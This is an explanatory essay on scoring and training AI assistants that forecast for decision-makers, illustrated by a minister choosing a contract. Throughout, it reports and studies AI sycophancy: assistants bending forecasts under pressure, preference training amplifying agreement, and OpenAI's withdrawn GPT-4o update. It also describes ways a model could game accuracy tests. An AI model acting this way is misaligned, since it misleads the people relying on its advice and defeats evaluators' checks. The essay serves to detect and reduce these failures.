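Under pressure, the assistant's wording can become firmer even if it never states a new number. Suppose it answers each complaint with a slightly firmer phrase. The second column shows the probability each reply conveys on the ICD 203 scale, taking "no" literally.

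| Reply | Probability conveyed | Better contract at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| "About 40%" | 40% | Shorter |
| "It's unlikely" | 20–45% | Shorter |
| "It's very unlikely" | 5–20% | Ten-year |
| "No" | 0% | Ten-year |

The advice reverses at the third reply, although the minister has supplied no new facts. Repeating the 40% every time prevents this.

If the minister will accept only one word, the assistant should explain that one word can answer only one question, and that the minister has to decide on the contract today. It should then answer "shorter". If the minister still wants one word about the technology, the assistant should say "No, by 60 to 40", which is hardly longer than "no" and much more honest. This follows both the developers' rules on honesty and the request to be brief.

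Leaders have pressed human analysts in the same way. Kent writes that when analysts said an estimate was impossible, their superiors might ask, "what are you paid for, anyway?" Others tried charm, saying that nobody expected perfect accuracy and that it would be a pity to have to ask people who knew far less. A minister today might tell an assistant that another chatbot gave a straight answer. The assistant should treat that like any other pushback and ask what evidence the other chatbot had.

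Sometimes people want certainty for practical reasons. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice*, by an economist who prepares population projections for local councils, reports that planners usually want a single number, partly because uncertainty is hard to explain to elected politicians. The claims office may also need one assumption for its budget. The assistant can offer a planning assumption, labelled as such: "The staffing plan can assume that a system will be on sale by the end of 2029." It should add that this is the case the department needs to prepare for, and that the forecast is still 40%.

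The label has to stay with the forecast when someone passes it on. Kent's office once had to produce tables, based largely on guesses, of how another country might divide up a stock of nuclear material. The office printed a caution across the tables in red in case someone separated them from the written warnings. A minister's aide may forward only one line of the assistant's answer to the finance team. "More likely not" on its own could lead the team to budget for the ten-year contract, so the number and the recommendation should be in the same sentence or in adjacent ones.

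### When the minister asks for a speech

The minister might then ask the assistant to write a speech saying AI is hype. This is a writing task, and the assistant can do it well. The speech gives the minister's view in the minister's voice, and listeners expect a politician to argue for one side. The assistant can therefore leave out the best arguments for AI, which it couldn't do in a sincere forecast.

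It still shouldn't contain invented facts. "Suppliers have promised this department a great deal, and I'll believe it when an auditor does" is a fair line for a sceptic. "Experts agree that no machine will do this work in our lifetimes" is false, and the assistant should replace it. Any failed pilots the minister mentions should be real.

Writing the speech shouldn't change the assistant's forecast. If the minister asks afterwards what it really thinks, the answer is still about 40%, because the assistant chose arguments for one side and learned nothing new by writing them down. A developer could test this by asking for the probability before and after the speech. The assistant might also add a note outside the speech, such as "This makes your case, but my own estimate is still about 40%", particularly if the minister is about to sign a contract.

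A memo recommending the ten-year contract needs different treatment, even if the minister asks for it in almost the same words, because officials would read it as advice and might commit the department based on it. The assistant can make the best case for the longer contract, including the 40 million it saves if no system arrives, but the memo should also give the 40% and the 20% threshold. If the minister wants those figures removed, the assistant should explain that without them officials can't tell that the cheaper contract is likely to cost more on average.

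## Scoring forecasts and the advice built on them

The assistant has given the minister a probability and a recommendation. The department would want to score both before relying on the assistant again. The scoring rule for the probability needs to be chosen carefully, because under some simple rules forecasters can expect a better score by misreporting what they believe.

### Scores that make honesty the best policy

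If a tester scores each forecast by the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), an assistant can score better by hiding its doubt. Suppose the true chance of an audited claims system is 40%. An assistant that says 40% has an average difference of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. An assistant that says a flat "no", which counts as 0%, has a difference of 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, for a lower average of 0.40.

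A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

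The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. A forecast that is 25 percentage points away from q adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to the average penalty.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Some researchers write scores so that higher is better and others so that lower is better (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*), but here lower is always better.

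| Forecast when the true chance is 40% | Average plain gap | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 15% | 0.43 | 0.3025 | 0.86 |
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | Infinite |

With an infinite penalty, one careless forecast of 0% would ruin a forecaster's whole record if the event happened, so testers usually cap the penalty. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) adjusted all forecasts to fall between 0.1% and 99.9%, which made the largest penalty about 6.9.

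The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on rare events. If an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%, the average Brier score is only 0.8% worse than if they had said 1%, but the average logarithmic penalty is 25% worse. The logarithmic score is the better choice if people will use the forecasts to prepare for unlikely disasters.

A formula that Turtel and colleagues use for a family of proper scores connects those scores to decisions. Suppose many people with different decision thresholds act on the same forecast. If the event happens, everyone whose threshold was above the forecast is unprotected. If it doesn't, everyone whose threshold was below the forecast has taken protection they didn't need. Adding up these losses, with equal weight on every threshold from 0 to 1, gives half the Brier score. The logarithmic score puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. Beta(2,8),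 one of the scores that Turtel and colleagues tested, puts the most weight on low thresholds. The average threshold under that weighting is 0.20, the same as the minister's.

### What makes up a Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that an average Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. For the three forecasters of software projects, the split is:

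| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (30% for every project) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 |
| B (60% or 10%) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.150 |
| C (95% or 2%) | 0.053 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.203 |

C discriminates as well as B, but overconfidence cancels nearly all the benefit. A and C have similar totals, but the split shows that C could improve a great deal by giving less extreme numbers, while A would have to learn something about the projects.

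Because the uncertainty part depends on the questions, Brier scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable. Even within one set, some questions affect the score more than others. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. Someone who predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% for each coin toss scores 0.125. Someone who says 5% for every rare event but cuts the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10, which looks better.

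### Scoring dates and quantities

A leader may ask when something will happen, or how much of it there will be. The forecaster can then give percentiles, which testers commonly score with the pinball loss, as Xu and colleagues note. If the forecaster gives x as the percentile τ (written as a fraction) and the outcome is y, the loss is

τ(y − x) if y is above x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if y is below x.

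The assistant's 40% amounts to a date forecast, because it puts the 40th percentile of the system's arrival at the end of 2029. The loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4 if the system arrives ten months after that date, and 0.6 × 10 = 6 if it arrives ten months before. Naming a date one month later would reduce the loss by 0.4 in the 60% of cases where the system arrives afterwards, and increase it by 0.6 in the 40% where it arrives before. Weighted by probability, both changes are 0.24, so shifting the date doesn't lower the assistant's expected loss.

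A date question also needs a cut-off. If the system never arrives, the loss grows without limit, so the tester might count any arrival after 2039 as 2039.

### Why forecasts about AI are hard to score

On the claims question alone, a sycophantic forecast of 15% has a 60% chance of scoring better than an honest 40%, because the event probably won't happen. The honest forecaster's advantage shows up only over many questions. It takes about 62 independent questions like this one for the average difference in their scores to reach two standard errors, a common minimum for telling a real difference from luck.

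Checking calibration takes more questions. Suppose an assistant has given many events a 40% chance, and a tester wants to know whether they happen 40% of the time or only 30%. The standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.4 × 0.6 / n), where n is the number of questions. For the gap of 0.10 to equal two standard errors, n must be 4 × 0.24 / 0.01 = 96. But with 96 questions, the tester would still miss a real difference of that size about half the time. Missing it only about a fifth of the time requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors, which raises n to 188.

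*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, written by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project, gives a similar figure of around 100 questions to separate skill from lucky guesses, which took the project nine months. Separating two good forecasters takes far more, because halving the gap between them quadruples the number of questions needed. The forecasting company FutureSearch gave nine AI agents the same 1,430 questions and could reliably separate only 22 of the 36 pairs (*The best forecasters agree with themselves*).

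Questions about AI are also far from independent, since many depend on how fast models improve. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, then n questions provide only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 96 questions are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above ten. A tester would learn more from questions in other fields and other years than from another hundred about AI in 2027.

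It can also take years to learn whether a forecast was right. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored its 2022 tournament, only 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the next large group was due to be resolved in 2030.

People may still dispute how a question was resolved. One question in that tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, but they were partly forecasting what one man would say. The independent audit in the minister's resolution criterion is meant to prevent such disputes.

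Wrongly recorded outcomes also distort scores. If a tester records 5% of outcomes wrongly, they will record an event with a true chance of 99% as a "yes" only 94% of the time, so a forecaster would score best by saying 94%. For an event with a 40% chance, the best forecast rises only to 41%.

### Nearer questions

A tester who can't wait until 2030 could score the assistant on an earlier event, such as whether a supplier submits a claims system for audit by the end of 2028. Suppose the assistant gives this a 50% chance. It also gives a 70% chance that the system will be on sale in time if a supplier submits one, and a 10% chance otherwise. These forecasts are consistent with its main forecast of 40%, since 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40.

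At the end of 2028 the tester can score the 50%, but not the 70% or the 10%. An assistant could predict very well which suppliers will apply and still be wrong about how many pass. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive". In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on risks up to 2100. The short-term scores therefore gave little reason to trust one side's long-term forecasts over the other's.

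### Past questions

A tester can score a model's forecasts within hours by asking it about events that have already happened and withholding everything published after a chosen date. But if the model has already seen the answer, the test measures its memory. Paleka and Goel's team describes three ways this can happen.

A test question can reveal its own answer. Suppose a 2025 test includes a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model can infer that the answer is no, because the tester already knows the outcome and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test, and 10% in another, had similar shortcuts.

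Search engines can leak later information too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic. The search engine had probably ranked old pages using what people cared about later.

A model's training data can also include events after its stated cutoff. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, gave the date of a mid-November meeting once the researchers told it that its cutoff was November. The answer may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed the meeting in October.

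Telling the model to ignore later facts doesn't work. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) says this is because models can't reliably date what they know. It proposes splitting a model's reasoning into separate claims, checking the date of each, and basing the forecast only on those that pass.

Even a faint memory of an event can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model would forecast 40% without any memory of the outcome, the event happened, and a half-remembered news story raises the forecast to 70%, halfway to certainty. Its Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09, three quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would bring. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this as a general rule in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assuming that leaked information never misleads.

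The researchers also deliberately leaked outcomes into the training data. They trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents stated how the events had turned out. Training on one such document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and training on 64 improved it by 0.063.

Testers usually look for leaked answers by checking whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. Four of five leading models failed it by doing better on earlier questions, even though all the questions had resolved after their cutoffs and they couldn't have memorised the answers. Their general knowledge was probably fresher for the earlier questions.

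A more reliable sign of a leak is a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cutoff, because knowledge goes stale gradually but memory of outcomes stops there. On forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie found that GPT-5.5's Brier score worsened by 0.078 at the cutoff, but they found no significant drop in accuracy for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5.4. On dated programming problems, the share that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved fell significantly at each model's own cutoff, by 9 to 10 percentage points compared with newer models. However, Zhang and Stadie's main comparison of forecasts could detect only leaks worth at least 0.05 to 0.11 in Brier score. The difference in score between an honest 40% and a sycophantic 15% is 0.0625, so a leak of that size could go unnoticed.

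This method also can't test long forecasts by current models. A three-year forecast can be scored today only if it starts from late 2023 or earlier, and current models have been trained on news from after that date. Testing an older model would avoid this problem but wouldn't show how well current models forecast.

### Consistency checks

Some errors are visible before any outcome is known. If an assistant gives a 40% chance that the claims system will be on sale by the end of 2029 and a 35% chance by the end of 2030, at least one number is wrong.

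*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests ten such rules. One is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Another is the multiplication rule behind the outside estimate of 45%. An assistant breaks this rule if it gives a 0.9 chance that AI will be capable and a 0.5 chance of a product if it is, but a 0.30 chance of both instead of 0.45. The researchers measured the size of each violation by treating the forecasts as betting odds and calculating how much a gambler could win from them without risk.

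The study then compared the results with the models' Brier scores. On questions from forecasting sites, violations of the multiplication rule had a correlation of 0.92 with worse forecasts. Other rules were much less informative. For the rule on an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions written from news articles. The study covered only a few models, all from 2024 or earlier. Better models may also simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

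Adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy one rule improved their consistency with that rule, but didn't reliably improve their consistency with the other rules or their accuracy, as measured by Brier score. For example, an assistant could make its probabilities add up to 1 by changing the one that was already correct.

FutureSearch says leading models now rarely break the logical rules outright, so it looks for forecasts that are logically possible but absurd together. Its example is an agent that gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. FutureSearch has a model find and repair such cases, then measures how far the forecasts had to move. Across nine agents, the consistency and accuracy rankings had a correlation of 0.85. The repairs improved all nine agents' Brier scores, four of them significantly.

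These repairs may have helped where the earlier ones didn't because the reviewing model added its own knowledge of the world, such as how unlikely an invasion of Austria is. Relying on the reviewer's knowledge also weakens the measure, since an agent that shares the reviewer's mistakes will look consistent. FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, considers consistency the best available guide to forecasts decades ahead. But its questions resolve within months, so it can't yet know whether the relationship between consistency and accuracy holds over decades.

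### Scoring against other forecasters

A tester can also compare an assistant's forecasts with other people's. Until a market question resolves, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scores a forecast by its squared difference from the previous day's crowd forecast, on the grounds that the crowd tends to get closer to the truth as the resolution date approaches.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, developed a way to score forecasts on questions that may never resolve. They divide good forecasters into two teams and pay each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and be honest, the best way to predict its answer is to look for the true answer.

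To test the idea, they asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win prizes for forecasts close to the truth, another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate (−0.53 and −0.52, where lower is better), and both were more accurate than the lottery group (−0.34).

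The group paid for matching the panel did slightly worse on a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of percentiles. But that measure used squared distances from the outcome, which isn't a proper score for percentiles because a forecaster would do best by giving the same best guess for every one. The result is therefore only weak evidence of whose ranges were better.

This method can score a forecast of what would happen under the contract the minister doesn't sign, even though that forecast can't be checked against a real outcome. Karger and colleagues used it similarly to compare 13 policies for fighting COVID-19.

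Scoring forecasts by how closely they match a panel's forecast fails when everyone makes the same mistake. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the date it did. Someone who said 60% would have had a squared error of 0.33 against the superforecasters' forecast and 0.16 against the outcome. Someone who said 2% would have had almost no error against the superforecasters' forecast, but 0.96 against the outcome. A forecaster who believed 60% but was paid to match the panel would have had to report a number close to 2%.

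Karger, Monrad and their colleagues list other ways it can fail. Everyone might settle on an easy answer such as zero, friends on opposite teams might collude, or forecasters might ignore evidence that they think only they have. For the last problem, the researchers suggest large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the whole team will miss it only 0.5% of the time. But 50 copies of one AI model may all search in the same places, and they can settle on the same easy answer without communicating.

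### A scorecard for advice

None of these substitutes is enough alone, and none scores the recommendation. The scorecard proposed below has five parts. Researchers have tested versions of most of them, but it is not yet known whether a high score on all five would predict good advice.

| Measure | What the tester does | How a model could do well on this measure alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Averages Brier scores on resolved questions and splits them into their parts | Copy a market price, or gamble on one scenario |
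| Independence | Runs the mirrored-asker test | Give the same number whatever the asker reports |
| Consistency | Asks logically related questions in separate conversations | Answer 50% to everything |
| Usable estimate | Checks for a probability attached to an event that someone could verify | Invent a number |
| Advice that follows | Compares the recommendation with the stated probability and the decision threshold | Choose the advice first and then a probability to fit it |

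A model can get a good accuracy score by gambling, because outcomes share causes. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress stays fast, and that each of 100 events has an 80% chance if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. An honest forecaster says 50% for each event and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler says 80% for each, and scores 0.16 if progress stays fast and 0.52 if it slows. The gambler does worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time, and when many models are compared, a gambler will probably rank first. Paleka and Goel's team quotes the winner of a 2022 contest as having tried to "maximize my probability of winning". The team recommends testing over several separate periods, because a gambler is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

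Copying market prices is easier to prevent, because a tester can hide the prices from the model or give credit only for forecasts that are more accurate than the prices. Dominus cites a model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

Calibration is also a poor target without the rest of the Brier score. Paleka and Goel's team gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but, like forecaster A, no help. Another gives five favourites, including the eventual pope, 10% each and the rest 0.5% each. This forecaster is worse calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

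The scorecard needs a separate measure for usable estimates because the Brier score hardly penalises an assistant for not answering the minister's question. When a model skips a question generated automatically from a dataset, Karger and colleagues record its answer as 50%. Compared with forecasting the true chance, this adds an average of only 0.01 to the Brier score if that chance is 40%, but 0.20 if it is 5%. For market questions they fill in the crowd's forecast, so a model that is worse than the crowd would improve its score by skipping them. They report that top models answer every question, but a minister's assistant has more opportunities to be vague.

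An assistant that tells the minister what they want to hear can give a dishonest forecast of 15%, recommend the ten-year contract, and still pass the last measure, because the advice follows from the number. The tester can catch this by changing the price and asking again. If the shorter contract costs 100 million more instead of 40 million more, the recommendation should change to the ten-year contract while the probability stays at 40%. If the probability changes with the price, the assistant is fitting its forecast to its advice.

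The tester shouldn't judge the recommendation by the outcome, since the shorter contract is the better choice today even if no system ever arrives.

Forecasts have to be scored for accuracy because an assistant that answers 50% to every question could do well on many of the other measures. It wouldn't change its number when flattered, the number would be easy to use, and its recommendations could follow from it. It would also pass several of the consistency checks, though it would fail the multiplication rule, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. It would recommend the right contract on the minister's question, but it would recommend the same contract to a department whose real chance was 5%. Only checking its forecasts against resolved questions can fully expose that error.

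A developer should set a minimum score for each measure rather than average them, because in an average, accurate forecasts of share prices could offset a tendency to flatter ministers. Testers can check every measure except accuracy as soon as a model is ready. They have to measure accuracy on other questions, using a few hundred spread across different fields and years.

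## Training a model to forecast without pleasing the asker

Developers usually train assistants to give replies that people like, and people can like a forecast years before anyone knows whether it was right. Training on events that have already happened avoids this problem, and several research groups have used it to make forecasts more accurate. It is less clear whether this training would also make a model stick to its forecast when a minister doubts it.

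### What preference training rewards

An assistant is trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones.

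*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that a small bias in those comparisons can grow during training. Suppose raters choose an agreeable forecast over an honest one 60% of the time. The standard method then gives the agreeable forecast a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by e^(0.41β), where β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward. A model that agreed with the minister 30% of the time before training would agree 39% of the time with β at 1, and 76% with β at 5.

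The effect almost disappears when the model is sure of its answer regardless of what the user thinks, because it then gives hardly any agreeable replies for training to amplify. Forecasts about 2029 leave more room for this drift because no model can be sure of them.

Raters may reward confidence, just as students preferred the overconfident financial adviser. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which models were more confident than accurate after post-training, and more confident than their pretrained versions.

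Even so, preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training, using three tests that covered facts, opinions and personal advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy after learning from example replies.

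In their results, rewarding correct answers clearly didn't remove the tendency to side with the user. OLMo 3 sided with the user's opinion 82% of the time after preference training, and 94% of the time after a further stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The other five changes at that stage were between about −1 and +4 points, so the large increase may be specific to OLMo 3.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions and found two tendencies with different origins. Every pretrained model already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The pretrained models rarely dropped an answer after an objection that gave no reason, but every later version did so more. Shifting towards the minister's "I think it's hype" and backing down at "Are you sure?"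 may therefore need separate remedies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment, and each change had looked beneficial on its own, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

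The checks before release had a similar weakness. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. A developer who judged forecasts by users' approval could make the same mistake. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days, but a flattering forecast about 2029 might go unnoticed for years.

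OpenAI promised afterwards to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI figures in which the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it still had the highest sycophancy score of the company's models.

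*GPT-5s Are Alive* counts this as a large improvement but raises the concern that training against obvious flattery will eventually teach models a kind that users don't notice. Such flattery would be easy to hide in a forecast, because a minister can't see that a model has changed a 40% to a 30% to please them.

### Training on resolved events

In this kind of training, the outcome of an event takes the place of the rater. One question used by Turtel and colleagues was whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. Training on it works like this:

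1. The developer picks an earlier date, here January 15, and gives the model the question and only the news published by then.
2. The model reasons through the question several times, and each attempt ends in a probability.
3. A separate system, which never sees the forecasts, reads later news and records whether the event happened.
4. A proper scoring rule, under which honest probabilities earn the best expected score, turns each forecast into a reward.
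5. The developer's software adjusts the model so that attempts that scored above the group's average become more likely, and the others less likely.

A forecast's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose the model makes a group of four forecasts for an event, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, and their average is −0.30.

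| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage if the true chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.02 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| 0.6 | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| 0.8 | +0.26 | −0.34 | −0.10 |

If an event happens, training on it alone pushes the model towards 0.8 and slightly away from 0.4, even if 0.4 was the right forecast. If the event doesn't happen, the push is towards 0.2. A forecast of 0.4 scores best only on average over many events. With these numbers, its lead over 0.8 takes about 24 events to reach two standard errors, and its lead over 0.2 takes about 96.

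Those counts assume that the events are independent and equally likely, and real training questions are neither. The model has to learn habits that work across thousands of different questions, such as how far to discount a politician's claim that a peace deal is "very close". It may also learn bad habits from lucky forecasts, since the update makes the whole chain of reasoning more likely, not just the number. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding forecasts based on a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise what happened instead of weighing what it knew.

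### How much the training helps

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, on 5,120 questions that software wrote from news articles. The model made four forecasts on each question, and the reward was the logarithmic score. On 293 questions that people wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

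The 27% improvement is less impressive because the untrained model was hardly better than answering 50% to every question, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. But the trained model beat an untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211. On 500 further questions written by software, the improvement was smaller, about 19%.

In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues compared five proper scoring rules as rewards for a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. They used 7,076 news questions for training and 965 for testing, with outcomes 7 to 90 days away. In the table, discrimination is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

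| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8), weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8), weighted towards 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Training with each of the five rewards improved the Brier score significantly. Four of them cut the calibration error by about half or more, but discrimination, the model's ability to tell which events would happen, barely rose.

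The ranking of the rewards is less certain. Turtel and colleagues trained only one model with each reward, from a single random seed, and another run might have changed the order. When they repeated the logarithmic and Brier versions with three seeds, the small differences in overall score changed from run to run. However, the Brier-trained model consistently drew more information from the evidence, while the log-trained model's forecasts had less random variation. A minister who asks only once has some reason to prefer the log-trained model, because nobody will average out the variation over several answers.

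Beta(2,8), the rule whose weighting suits the minister's threshold, was unremarkable on these measures, but the study didn't test decisions.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

A developer could more simply reward a model for naming the likelier outcome. It would then learn to answer "no" to the minister and gain nothing from knowing that the chance of a yes was 40% and not 4%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, studied this problem with factual questions. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, give an answer and its confidence q that the answer was right, and used the reward

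reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model does best by stating q = p, and its expected reward is then p². It therefore gains both by finding better answers and by being honest about its confidence.

On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, a model rewarded only for correct answers had a calibration error of 0.37. With the combined reward, the error was 0.03, and accuracy was almost the same (62% compared with 63%).

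The logarithmic score doesn't work in this formula because the model would learn to give absurd answers. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of about −0.31, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0.

A forecasting assistant could exploit a similar loophole if it chose its own resolution criterion. Under the Brier score, the average penalty is 0.24 for an honest forecast of 40% and about 0.01 for one of 1%. A model that could choose any event to stand in for the minister's vague question would score best by picking one that almost certainly won't happen, such as a system handling every claim by next week. A developer therefore has to set the event before scoring the forecast, and judge the choice of event separately.

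### Forecasting the same event again

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search for its own evidence and to forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. They scored all forecasts of an event against its final outcome. They used 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, which gave 3,965 combinations of event and date.

On 230 later events, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (Many questions had more than two possible answers, and this version of the score adds the squared errors for all of them, so it can reach 2.) A model trained on the same events with only one date each scored 0.668. Training on several dates helped most when the outcome was furthest away. It improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before an event resolved and by 0.017 for forecasts made in the last three days.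 However, the model trained on several dates also saw almost four times as many different situations.

Ye and colleagues tested where the gains came from by giving different models identical sets of articles. The trained model still scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. The articles the trained model had found improved each model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. As in the comparison of scoring rules, most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

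They also found a way to spoil a proper scoring rule. A common version of this training method divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, so that every group has a similar influence. Suppose the true chance is 40% and the model's forecasts are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.098 if the event happens and 0.066 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers shrinks the lesson from events that happen more than the lesson from events that don't. By the formula that Ye and colleagues derive for large groups, the model would then learn to aim for odds of

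(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.066 / 0.098) ≈ 0.445,

which is a probability of about 31%.

The error then compounds. Once the forecasts cluster around 31%, the target falls to about 23%, then to about 16%, which is below the minister's threshold of 20%. The assistant would recommend the wrong contract because of a routine step in its training software.

In experiments with two scoring rules, dividing by the standard deviation made the model's probabilities too extreme and its scores steadily worse, but the answer it rated most likely was right about as often as before. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Ye and colleagues left the division out of their main system, and Turtel and colleagues left it out in both of their studies.

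### Training independence from the asker

In these studies, the training prompts contain a question and evidence but no opinion from the asker, so training never rewards the model for resisting a sceptic. Researchers have tested remedies for sycophancy separately, mostly on questions with known answers.

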